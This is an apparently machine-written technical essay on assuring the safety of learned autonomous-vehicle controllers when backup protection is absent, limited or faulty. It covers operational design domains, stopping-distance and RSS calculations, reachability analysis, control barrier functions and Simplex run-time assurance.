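# Safety assurance for learned control of autonomous vehicles when backup protection is degraded

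## What protects a vehicle that a learned system drives?

In an autonomous vehicle, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking in response to what the sensors detect. Much of that software now comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program, usually a neural network, to recorded or simulated driving instead of writing its rules themselves. A learned controller is driving software whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from this kind of training.

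Learned controllers make mistakes, and their developers have mostly relied on backup protection, which means people or systems, separate from the controller, that are meant to prevent harm when it errs. The backup may be a person behind the wheel, a remote operator, an automatic braking system or a spare computer. Safety assurance, the work of showing with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe, depends heavily on this protection and becomes much harder when the backup is missing, weak or broken.

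### What the learned controller does, and how it goes wrong

Driving software traditionally works in stages. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, lists four: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images and radar returns into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead. Prediction, which the survey counts as part of perception, estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking commands. A trained network can perform any of these stages.

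An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to drive well. In the simplest version, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. The usual example is PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations and drove a car on real roads. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many newer systems keep intermediate maps and object lists, and count as end-to-end because training shapes every part around the eventual plan. With separate modules, an engineer can inspect the perception output and see that a cyclist is missing. The weakness of this design is in the connections between modules, because a perception module can score well on a detection metric that has little to do with whether the car then plans safely.

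A learned controller's errors are hard to list in advance. With an ordinary brake controller, an engineer can ask what happens when each part breaks. A learned controller can do the wrong thing even when every part is working, because the scene in front of it may not match its training data, and nobody can list every possible scene.

Errors also compound, as Guan and colleagues describe for networks that imitate human drivers. A small deviation from what the human would have done puts the car in a position that is rare in the training data. The network performs worse there and deviates further, until the car leaves its route or hits something. One remedy, used in the ChauffeurNet system, was to add artificial disturbances to the training examples so that the network could learn to recover. This presumably helps most with disturbances like those added.

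A common, inexpensive form of testing can miss this failure. Testers replay a recorded drive and measure how far the network's planned path lies from the path the human took. The network's plans don't change how the recorded car moves, so small errors can't grow.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have mathematically verified some neural network controllers, but that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. By comparison, commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours.

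### Who must respond to a failure

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual vocabulary for dividing driving between a person and an automated system. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which are useful for safety assurance mainly because they specify who must act when something breaks.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must respond to a failure |
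|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver |
| 1 and 2 | The system steers, or controls speed, or both; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system | A person who stands ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds its maker designed it for) | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human driver could manage | The system |

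SAE International gives examples of how the response to a failure differs by level. At Level 1, if a camera fails and the car can no longer find the lane markings, the steering feature shows a warning and switches itself off, and the driver must steer immediately. At Level 3, if a radar fails, the system requests a takeover, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. At Level 4, if the main electrical supply fails, the vehicle uses a second power source to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

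The levels describe the job that a design gives to each party, not how well they do it. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 feature controls the speed still has the role of driver. A safety argument that cites only the level therefore rests on the unproven assumption that each party does its job well.

### Four kinds of backup

A person in the vehicle is the most versatile backup, because people can recognise trouble that no engineer anticipated, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. But people react slowly. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so if someone needs two seconds to look up and find the pedal, the car travels about 56 metres before braking starts. SAE International puts the Level 3 handover at "at least several seconds", which is acceptable for a fault that leaves the car drivable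 but too long when a pedestrian is already in the headlights. This backup also depends on the person paying attention, and the person in an Uber test car was not doing so before it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Remote support can mean remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, or remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. In SAE International's example of remote driving, a vehicle reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are rerouting traffic, and a remote person takes over and drives it around the scene. Remote support suits a vehicle that can wait, but not one that is two seconds from a collision, because the video must reach the operator, the operator must make sense of it, and the response must travel back. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, now publishes guidance on training and testing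 remote assistants for Level 4 and 5 vehicles and calls their work an important operational function (AVSC, 2026).

Automatic protection acts quickly. A familiar form is automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an imminent collision and the car brakes without waiting for a person. SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the 2024 US standard, which requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph with a vehicle and 45 mph with a pedestrian. The avoidance requirement does not cover a learned controller's error of steering across the centre line into oncoming traffic.

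A broader form of automatic protection pairs the learned controller with a monitor and a simpler controller that engineers can verify. The simpler controller takes over when the monitor predicts that the vehicle is about to leave the state envelope (the positions and speeds from which it can still avoid harm). Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an example from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter equipped with such a system passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him of his altitude, and his instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, the automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

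A human pilot was flying in that case, but the monitor works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying, and whatever the reason for the bad flying. Verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complicated, and engineers do not have to start the verification again for each new version of the controller. But the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle, so it does not cover a vehicle whose behavior departs far enough from that model, for instance on ice. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a system should raise confidence in safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with.

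Duplicate hardware guards against parts that break. A second power supply takes over if the first fails. Two processors run the same calculation, and a circuit compares their outputs on every cycle, so it detects a disagreement almost instantly. But two identical parts can fail together. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, describes a pair of temperature sensors that report a fault when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift the same way, the difference stays small and the comparison doesn't detect the drift.

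Design errors are worse in this respect. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that plain duplication cannot prevent them, since both copies carry the same flaw. This applies fully to learned controllers. If two computers run the same network on the same image of an overturned truck and the network fails to detect the truck, both will classify the road as clear.

### Absent, limited and faulty protection

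Backup protection is degraded when it is absent, works only in some conditions, or is faulty, whether or not anyone has noticed.

A driverless taxi is a common example of a vehicle with no human backup, since the passenger is not a driver and has no duty to watch the road. In a vehicle without manual controls, passengers could not take over even if they tried. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, proposed letting fully automated vehicles of this kind omit the brake pedal, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. One argument for the change is that a pedal within a passenger's reach could be a hazard. The proposal would still require braking controls on board, so a system that could only send brake commands from outside the vehicle would not qualify.

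Many drivers now have limited protection. Emergency braking that stops the car for a pedestrian at noon may fail to do so on an unlit road. Preliminary NHTSA tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). In November 2026 the agency proposed to give major manufacturers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet the 2024 standard. These systems work as their makers designed them to, and a safety argument that credits them with more protection than that is wrong.

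A minor collision can leave a car with faulty protection. For example, a driver in a car park might back into another car and turn the radar behind its front bumper a few degrees off its axis. The paint would be barely scratched, and the car would drive exactly as it did before.

### Faults that come to light and faults that stay hidden

The car can respond to the fault only if it detects it. It can then warn the driver, slow down or pull over. The US rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) already requires a car to detect malfunctions of its emergency braking, including those caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to show the driver a warning light. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the 2026 proposal would add procedures to check that the detection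 works.

A latent fault is one that nobody notices until a test or an emergency exposes it. The international electrical vocabulary lists "dormant failure" as a synonym (Electropedia, *latent fault*, 1999). A latent fault does no harm by itself. The car with the crooked radar can run for months without incident because ordinary trips never use emergency braking. Harm comes when a second fault occurs in the system that the backup was meant to cover. Engineers call this combination a dual-point failure.

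Microchip defines a fault as latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not perceive it. A driverless vehicle has only the first of these two means of detection. NHTSA's brake proposal would make the warning light visible from every seat, but a passenger who sees it has no brake pedal.

Latent faults also undercut the standard plan for coping with failures. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for handling failures and finds that most methods for faults inside the vehicle are reactive. For example, the system switches to a backup when it detects a sensor failure. The guarantees of these methods assume that the vehicle has observed the fault or reliably inferred it, so they don't cover a latent fault, which never triggers the switch.

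### Missed and false interventions

A backup can fail by not acting when the vehicle needs it to, as when emergency braking does not engage for a stopped car. This is called a missed intervention. It can also act when there is no need, such as by braking hard on an empty road, which is called a false intervention. Because the backup must act on uncertain evidence, changing how readily it intervenes reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. If its makers let it brake on weaker evidence, it will brake for more real obstacles but also for more shadows.

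False interventions can themselves be dangerous. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, some of which ended with the truck completely stopped in a travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Truck drivers have told regulators of systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a curve. Another Land Line article, *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. Land Line is on the truckers' side of this dispute, and we can't calculate a failure rate from 18 complaints without knowing how many trucks were on the road and how far they drove. But the problem's existence is not really in doubt, since the US standard for cars includes two tests for false activation.

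Suppose a vehicle with a learned controller has such a system. The vehicle needs emergency braking once in 100,000 miles, and the system brakes unnecessarily once in 5,000. Even if the system never misses a real emergency, 20 of its 21 interventions over those 100,000 miles are false. The developers see a car that keeps stopping for no reason. Each false stop interrupts their testing of the controller, upsets anyone on board, and risks a collision from behind. The one justified stop prevents a crash, but the records may not show that it did.

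So there is steady pressure to require stronger evidence before the backup system brakes, or to switch it off while the learned controller drives. Either change makes the next week of testing go better. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false interventions but also prevents some necessary ones, and switching the system off prevents all of them. The loss goes unnoticed until the learned controller makes an error that the backup would have caught. With a true emergency only once in 100,000 miles, a few thousand miles of smooth test driving would probably not reveal it.

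## How is a safe operating envelope defined?

Engineers can classify an intervention as missed or false only after they have defined where the vehicle may safely be. They do this at two levels. The operational design domain limits the conditions in which the vehicle drives, and the state envelope limits its motion from moment to moment, such as how close it may get to the car in front at its current speed. A vehicle can be within its domain, on a dry motorway at noon, and still be one second from a crash that braking cannot prevent.

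### Writing down the operational design domain

Under SAE International's definition, the operational design domain can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and requirements for the road and its traffic. A company's domain might be every motorway in a country, in daylight and below 100 km/h, or it might be eleven streets around an airport.

ISO 34503, an international standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, gives makers a common format for describing a vehicle's operational design domain. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, or roughly the road, the weather and the traffic (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The standard separately defines the target operational domain as the conditions in which people expect to use the vehicle. If the target domain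 includes snow and the design domain doesn't, the vehicle has to stay in the depot on snowy days.

A list of operating conditions does not specify what the vehicle must do in them. For example, "urban streets in rain" does not specify whether the vehicle has to give way to a cyclist who wobbles around a puddle. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats this gap as an obstacle to certification and tries to fill it with a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, which it combines with the listed conditions to generate test scenarios.

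The domain shortens the safety case (the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use). For example, a developer who excludes snow does not have to show that the vehicle is safe in snow. But *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that the argument is incomplete until the developer also ensures that the vehicle will not leave the domain.

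### Detecting an exit

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines monitoring of the domain as checking whether current conditions, as the vehicle's sensors measure them, satisfy the written specification. The comparison is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in measuring the conditions. Speed, location and time of day are easy to measure, but "heavy rain" needs a threshold and a sensor that can detect when the rain has crossed it. The paper notes that techniques for such measurements remain largely unstandardised.

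*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to describe driving scenes in terms drawn from ISO 34503. This could cover conditions for which no dedicated sensor exists. However, the check on a learned controller is then itself a learned component, and if both depend on the same cameras, glare that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other.

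Safe operating envelopes are also hard to define for learned controllers, a difficulty that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes in a study of vision-based aircraft landing. Engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions, so the specified domain may not match the training data. For example, the specification might include "daylight" although the training images contain hardly any low winter sun. On a January afternoon, the vehicle would then be within its specification while the network received images unlike almost all of its training images.

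When a vehicle reaches the border of its domain, ISO 34503 calls for the system either to hand over to a person who stands ready or to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the driving that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Both responses depend on the system detecting the border. If it doesn't, according to Brettin and colleagues, the vehicle may go on driving normally, but nobody has established that it could stop safely if something then failed. They class this as an unsafe state even though nothing has gone wrong yet. They also note that a sharp numerical border can make a vehicle cross back and forth without detecting it, for example when the domain ends at 90% humidity and the humidity hovers around that figure.

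The boundary of the operating envelope also allows some tolerance. Under SAE International's definitions, a system that continues briefly after a sudden change, such as a squall or a stretch of hidden lane markings, has not necessarily left the envelope.

### Narrowing the domain after a fault

The operational design domain that engineers specify at design time assumes that the vehicle's equipment works. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle keep a working copy of this domain and narrow it as equipment fails. For example, if a sensor fault shortens the distance at which the vehicle can detect other cars, the vehicle can operate in only part of its domain, perhaps the slower roads. Colwell calls this part a restricted operational domain.

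*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a scheme in which health monitors watch the equipment and report to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. A supervisor program then selects a mode of operation. Colwell implemented the design on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle, which showed that engineers can build it but not how many crashes it would prevent.

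Another way to get the same flexibility is to divide the domain in advance. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes "micro-ODDs", small regions of the domain with strict limits and their own driving rules. An icy road could be one region and a dry road at 50 km/h another. A region can also encode a response to a fault, such as a separate following distance for a vehicle with weak brakes on a dry road.

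Brettin and colleagues tie the domain more directly to the backup. Under their rule, a vehicle may operate only where it can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person or system driving it stops doing so. They write about vehicles with remote operators, but the rule would make sense for any vehicle. A fault that removes the ability to stop safely therefore leaves the vehicle with nowhere it may operate, however well the learned controller is driving. This is stricter than Colwell's scheme, in which the vehicle continues with whatever still works.

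Most vehicles will probably need something between the two. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that engineers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working. But the domain narrows only after a fault is detected, so the car with the crooked radar keeps its full domain because its software has no record of the damage.

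### Invariant sets

The state envelope needs a more exact definition than "not crashing". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but it will hit the wall in little more than a hundredth of a second whatever the driver does.

What the engineer wants is a set of states that the vehicle can stay in. A state, written x, is a list of the numbers that describe the situation, such as position, speed and the distance to the car ahead. A set S is forward invariant, or simply invariant, if a vehicle that starts in S stays in S:

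if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t.

If a set of states S is invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts in S stays in S, and S contains no collisions, then a vehicle that starts in S never collides. The car two feet from the wall is not in any such set.

Invariance depends on both the vehicle and its controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that whether a safe set exists, and how large it is, depends on the controller. For example, a controller that brakes hard can stop a car short of a wall that it would hit under a gentler controller. The viability kernel is the largest set of states within which any controller could keep the vehicle, given the limits of its brakes and steering. It is the mathematical form of the state envelope. The recoverable set is the smaller set within which one particular backup controller can keep the vehicle. If the backup can only brake,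 and an obstacle is so close that only a swerve would avoid it, the vehicle may be inside its state envelope but outside the recoverable set.

Engineers can find such a set by deriving a formula for its boundary before the vehicle drives. The formula makes the check on the road very quick, but for complicated vehicles the derivation becomes intractable or gives a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the vehicle can simulate its backup as it drives to check whether it would stop without hitting anything if the backup took over at that moment. Each check needs only one short simulation, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

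### How a fault changes the stopping distance

The simplest state envelope concerns a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. The vehicle travels at speed v, takes a time t to react, and then brakes with a constant deceleration b. It covers vt during the reaction and v²/(2b) during the braking, so the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² covers 10 m before the brakes act and 33.3 m afterwards, or 43.3 m in all. If its sensors can detect an obstacle on a dark road up to 43.3 m away, the car is exactly at the edge of its envelope.

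A brake fault might halve the deceleration to 3 m/s². Or the automatic braking, which reacts in 0.5 seconds, might fail and leave the braking to an alert person, who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

| Condition | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that fits 43.3 m | Impact speed if the car stays at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 0.5 s, braking 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 20 m/s | none |
| Reaction 0.5 s, braking 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 14.7 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
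| Reaction 1.5 s, braking 6 m/s² | 63.3 m | 15.5 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| Reaction 1.5 s, braking 3 m/s² | 96.7 m | 12.2 m/s | 17.9 m/s |

The road, obstacle and learned controller are the same in every row, so whether 20 m/s (72 km/h) is safe depends only on the equipment that would stop the car. A claim that the vehicle is safe at that speed on this road is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which backup must be working.

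Halving the braking adds v²/12 to the stopping distance, while the extra second of reaction adds v. The slow reaction therefore adds more distance below 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), and the weak brakes add more above it. Yet at 20 m/s the slow reaction leads to the harder impact, because the car covers 30 of its 43.3 m before it begins to slow down. At that speed, ranking the faults by stopping distance gives a different order from ranking them by impact speed.

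If the fault is latent, the car's software still uses the figures from the first row. It therefore calculates that 20 m/s is safe, and the car continues at that speed.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most obstacles on a road are moving, so the envelope depends on what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that handles this by making explicit assumptions about those drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) says that RSS aims to provide rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions for those who comply.

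The central rule gives the minimum distance behind another car. In the worst case that RSS considers, the leading car brakes as hard as it can, the follower happens to be accelerating at that moment and continues to do so until it reacts, and then it brakes less hard than the leader. If v is the follower's speed and u the leader's, the minimum distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

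or zero if this comes out negative. Here t is the follower's reaction time, a the hardest it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is sure to achieve. B is the hardest braking that it expects of the leader. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the distance the leader covers before it stops. With a stationary leader and no acceleration, the formula becomes the stopping distance above.

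RSS pairs this distance with a proper response, a fixed way of acting when the gap becomes too small. The follower may drive freely within the acceleration limit for the time t, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies formal verification to RSS, explains that at a safe distance the car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. A learned controller can therefore drive in any style it has learned, as long as it keeps a safe distance.

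This provably prevents rear-end collisions. Two cars can't collide unless the gap between them first becomes unsafe. At that instant, the gap equals the minimum distance, which is defined to be long enough for the follower to react and stop. So either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops without touching the leader, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) expresses every RSS rule in this form, as a condition and a response that avoids collision if it begins while the condition holds.

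The formula assumes that the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses. RSS has similar rules for other situations. For example, when two cars approach each other in one lane, both are expected to brake, with the one on the wrong side of the road braking harder.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 22 m. If the follower's braking drops to 3 m/s², the gap rises to 58.8 m. If its reaction time rises to 1.5 s instead, the gap rises to 51.3 m. Each of these faults, taken from the stopping-distance example, more than doubles the gap required in ordinary traffic.

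Koopman and colleagues found a case that the formula doesn't cover. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision during braking if the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s², and both brake at once. The formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 m, but the follower gains 12.5 m on the leader in the first 2.5 seconds, while it is still the faster car. With a starting gap of 10 m, it hits the leader after about 1.4 seconds, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. The original theorem is still valid because its proof assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower. The formula would become unsafe if engineers shortened the gap behind a lorry because they knew that it braked poorly. Koopman and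 colleagues supply a corrected formula that also checks the gap during braking.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Engineers must derive a separate RSS formula for each traffic situation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the envelope for any vehicle whose motion they can describe with equations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a two-player game. One player controls the vehicle and tries to keep it out of a set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The opponent controls everything else, such as another car or the wind, and tries to force the vehicle into one of those states.

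Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, negative if x is itself unsafe. Each state gets a value V(x), the closest that the vehicle will come to an unsafe state within the next T seconds if both players play perfectly:

V(x) = min over w, max over c, of the smallest l(x(s)) for s from 0 to T.

Here c stands for the vehicle's controls and w for the opponent's actions. From any state x where V(x) is zero or less, the opponent can force a collision within T seconds whatever the vehicle does. These states form the backward reachable tube, and the state envelope is every state outside it.

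A computer finds V by working backwards in time. At the end of the period no time is left for anything to happen, so V equals l. For earlier times it solves

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, where H = max over c, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, c, w).

The function f gives the state's rate of change under the two players' actions, so H is the best rate of change in the safety margin that the vehicle can secure against the opponent's strongest reply. The term l(x) − V keeps V from exceeding the present distance, since the closest approach can't be further away than the vehicle is now. For a car braking towards a wall at distance D, with T long enough for it to stop, V = D − v²/(2b), which is the stopping-distance rule without the reaction time.

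This method assumes only that other drivers' actions stay within bounds the engineers choose, such as a maximum braking rate, not that the drivers are reasonable. Within those bounds, it allows for the most harmful action at every instant, and it lets the other driver see the vehicle's choice before responding. Bansal and colleagues explain that real drivers are not expected to behave this way, but that one of their possible actions will be the worst for whatever the vehicle chose. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative for this reason.

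The method's main practical problem is the amount of computation it needs. The computer divides the states into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Engineers usually do the calculation in advance and let the vehicle look up the answer, a step that *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) describes as near-instant.

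A stored table assumes the braking performance that engineers expected when they computed it, which is a weakness for a vehicle with degraded protection. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) partly addresses this by computing sets that depend on adjustable parameters, so that the vehicle can switch to a different envelope when a parameter changes. Braking strength could be one of these parameters, provided the vehicle can estimate it while driving.

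### Control barrier functions

Reachability analysis identifies the boundary of the envelope and the control that keeps the vehicle inside when it reaches that boundary. It does not restrict the vehicle before then, so a passenger might feel no correction until the brakes engage at full force. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual.

The engineer picks a function h(x) that measures the safety margin, positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The condition is that in every state in the set, some available control u must satisfy

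dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the vehicle's equation of motion is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition reads

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The condition allows the margin to shrink, but only slowly when little is left, and not at all at the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the main theorem, that if such a function exists, controls that satisfy the condition keep the set invariant. A program can then take the learned controller's output and apply the nearest control that meets the condition, which is one form of run-time assurance. The rule is particularly simple when there is only one control to correct, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) shows for car following.

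In the earlier example of the car and the wall, h = D − v²/(2b) if we ignore reaction time. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h per second, the condition is that acceleration must not exceed b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s with maximum braking of 6 m/s², the car may hold its speed at 53.3 m from the wall. At 43.3 m it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 m it must brake at the full 6 m/s².

Now suppose that the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², but the program still uses the old, higher value. The car needs 66.7 m to stop. At 53.3 m from the wall, the program still lets it hold its speed, so the car crashes even though the mathematics is correct.

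The engineer must also choose h carefully. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives an example in which a plausible choice fails at some states, and concludes that the safe set must suit the vehicle's dynamics. In the example of the car and the wall, if the engineer chose the distance D itself as the margin, its rate of change would be −v, which the brakes can't alter at that instant. Close to the wall at speed, no available control would then satisfy the condition.

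When the obstacle is a moving car rather than a fixed wall, dh/dt also depends on that car's motion, so the engineer must either measure its acceleration or assume a limit on it. All three methods therefore include some form of assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake (B in RSS).

### Do worst-case envelopes make driving impractical?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a vehicle held to the most demanding kind of safety may never get anywhere. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side, cannot ensure that none of them will swerve into it. The researchers write that forbidding such positions "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

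Less extreme caution also disrupts driving. If the car in the RSS example assumes no limit on how hard the leader might brake, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which increases the minimum gap from 22 m to 47 m. In busy traffic, other drivers would pull into that gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

RSS answers the objection by requiring only what a careful person would do. The law in many countries expects drivers to take reasonable care, which includes being ready for ordinary mistakes by others but not for every physical possibility. RSS expresses this standard in numbers, which its developers want regulators to set. With B at 8 m/s², the 22 m gap takes 1.1 seconds to cover at that speed, less than the two seconds drivers are commonly told to leave. An envelope of this size doesn't block traffic, so I think the objection applies only to worst-case reasoning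 that sets no limits on what could happen.

RSS guarantees only that the vehicle will not cause a crash, so its passengers could still be in one that someone else causes. The proof also fails when the assumed limit is wrong. If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the follower reacts as badly as the formula allows, the follower needs 5 m more than it has and hits the leader at about 28 km/h. Koopman and colleagues argue that a "worst case" that holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem", and they list ordinary reasons why a car might outbrake an assumed limit, including better brakes or tyres that its owner fitted later.

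The road surface is a greater concern. On ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s with a half-second reaction time needs 210 m to stop. A car must allow for this distance in icy conditions, but it would be useless if it always did so. This is the main reason for using micro-ODDs, which are small regions of the operational design domain. Engineers prove safety separately for each region, with limits that fit it, so all the uncertainty is in whether the vehicle has selected the right region. If the car mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the proof is still exact but doesn't apply to the road the car is on.

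*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the envelope by allowing temporary violations. In a racing simulator, a neural network steered a car along a series of waypoints. The researchers had proved that the car could always reach the next waypoint within its speed range if it met a certain condition. Small disturbances kept breaking this condition, and switching to a cautious fallback each time would have disrupted the driving. They therefore let the network continue through a violation as long as a short forward calculation showed no collision ahead. The car stayed on the track with fewer interventions, but during violations it had only a short-term guarantee, which depended on an accurate model of the car.

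None of these replies helps with faults in the vehicle itself. A regulator can decide how hard other drivers may reasonably brake, but the vehicle's own reaction time t and braking b are physical facts that regulation can't change. Koopman and colleagues note that overheated brakes, water, worn tyres or a damaged actuator can reduce b without warning. A vehicle that can't measure t and b has to assume the worst values that an undetected fault could cause. In the stopping-distance example, this limits it to 12.2 m/s at all times, while a vehicle that can confirm its brakes and backup are sound could drive at 20 m/s on the same road.

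## How does automatic protection work, and what is left when it is faulty?

A state envelope protects a vehicle only if something on board keeps the vehicle inside it. Run-time assurance does this by placing two components between the learned controller and the vehicle. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the brakes and steering, and a baseline controller takes over when a command fails the check. The safety proof covers only these two components.

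The best-known form of run-time assurance is Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can step in.

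### One control cycle, step by step

In each control cycle, which repeats many times a second, the learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command. The monitor then predicts what state the vehicle would be in one cycle later if it carried out that command. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline controller can keep the vehicle safe, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and the baseline controller takes over. Because the monitor acts on a prediction, the vehicle is still in the recoverable set when the baseline controller takes over, so that controller's guarantee applies.

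Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its baseline controller needs 0.5 s to act and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it can stop the car within 43.3 m. The protection system checks the learned controller's commands 20 times a second, and the car moves 1 m between checks. When the obstacle is 44.5 m away, the learned controller proposes to hold the speed. At the next check the car would be 43.5 m away and could still stop, so the protection system allows the command. At that check, the same command would bring the car to 42.5 m, which is too close to stop in time. The baseline controller therefore takes over at 43.5 m and stops the car less than 20 cm short of the obstacle.

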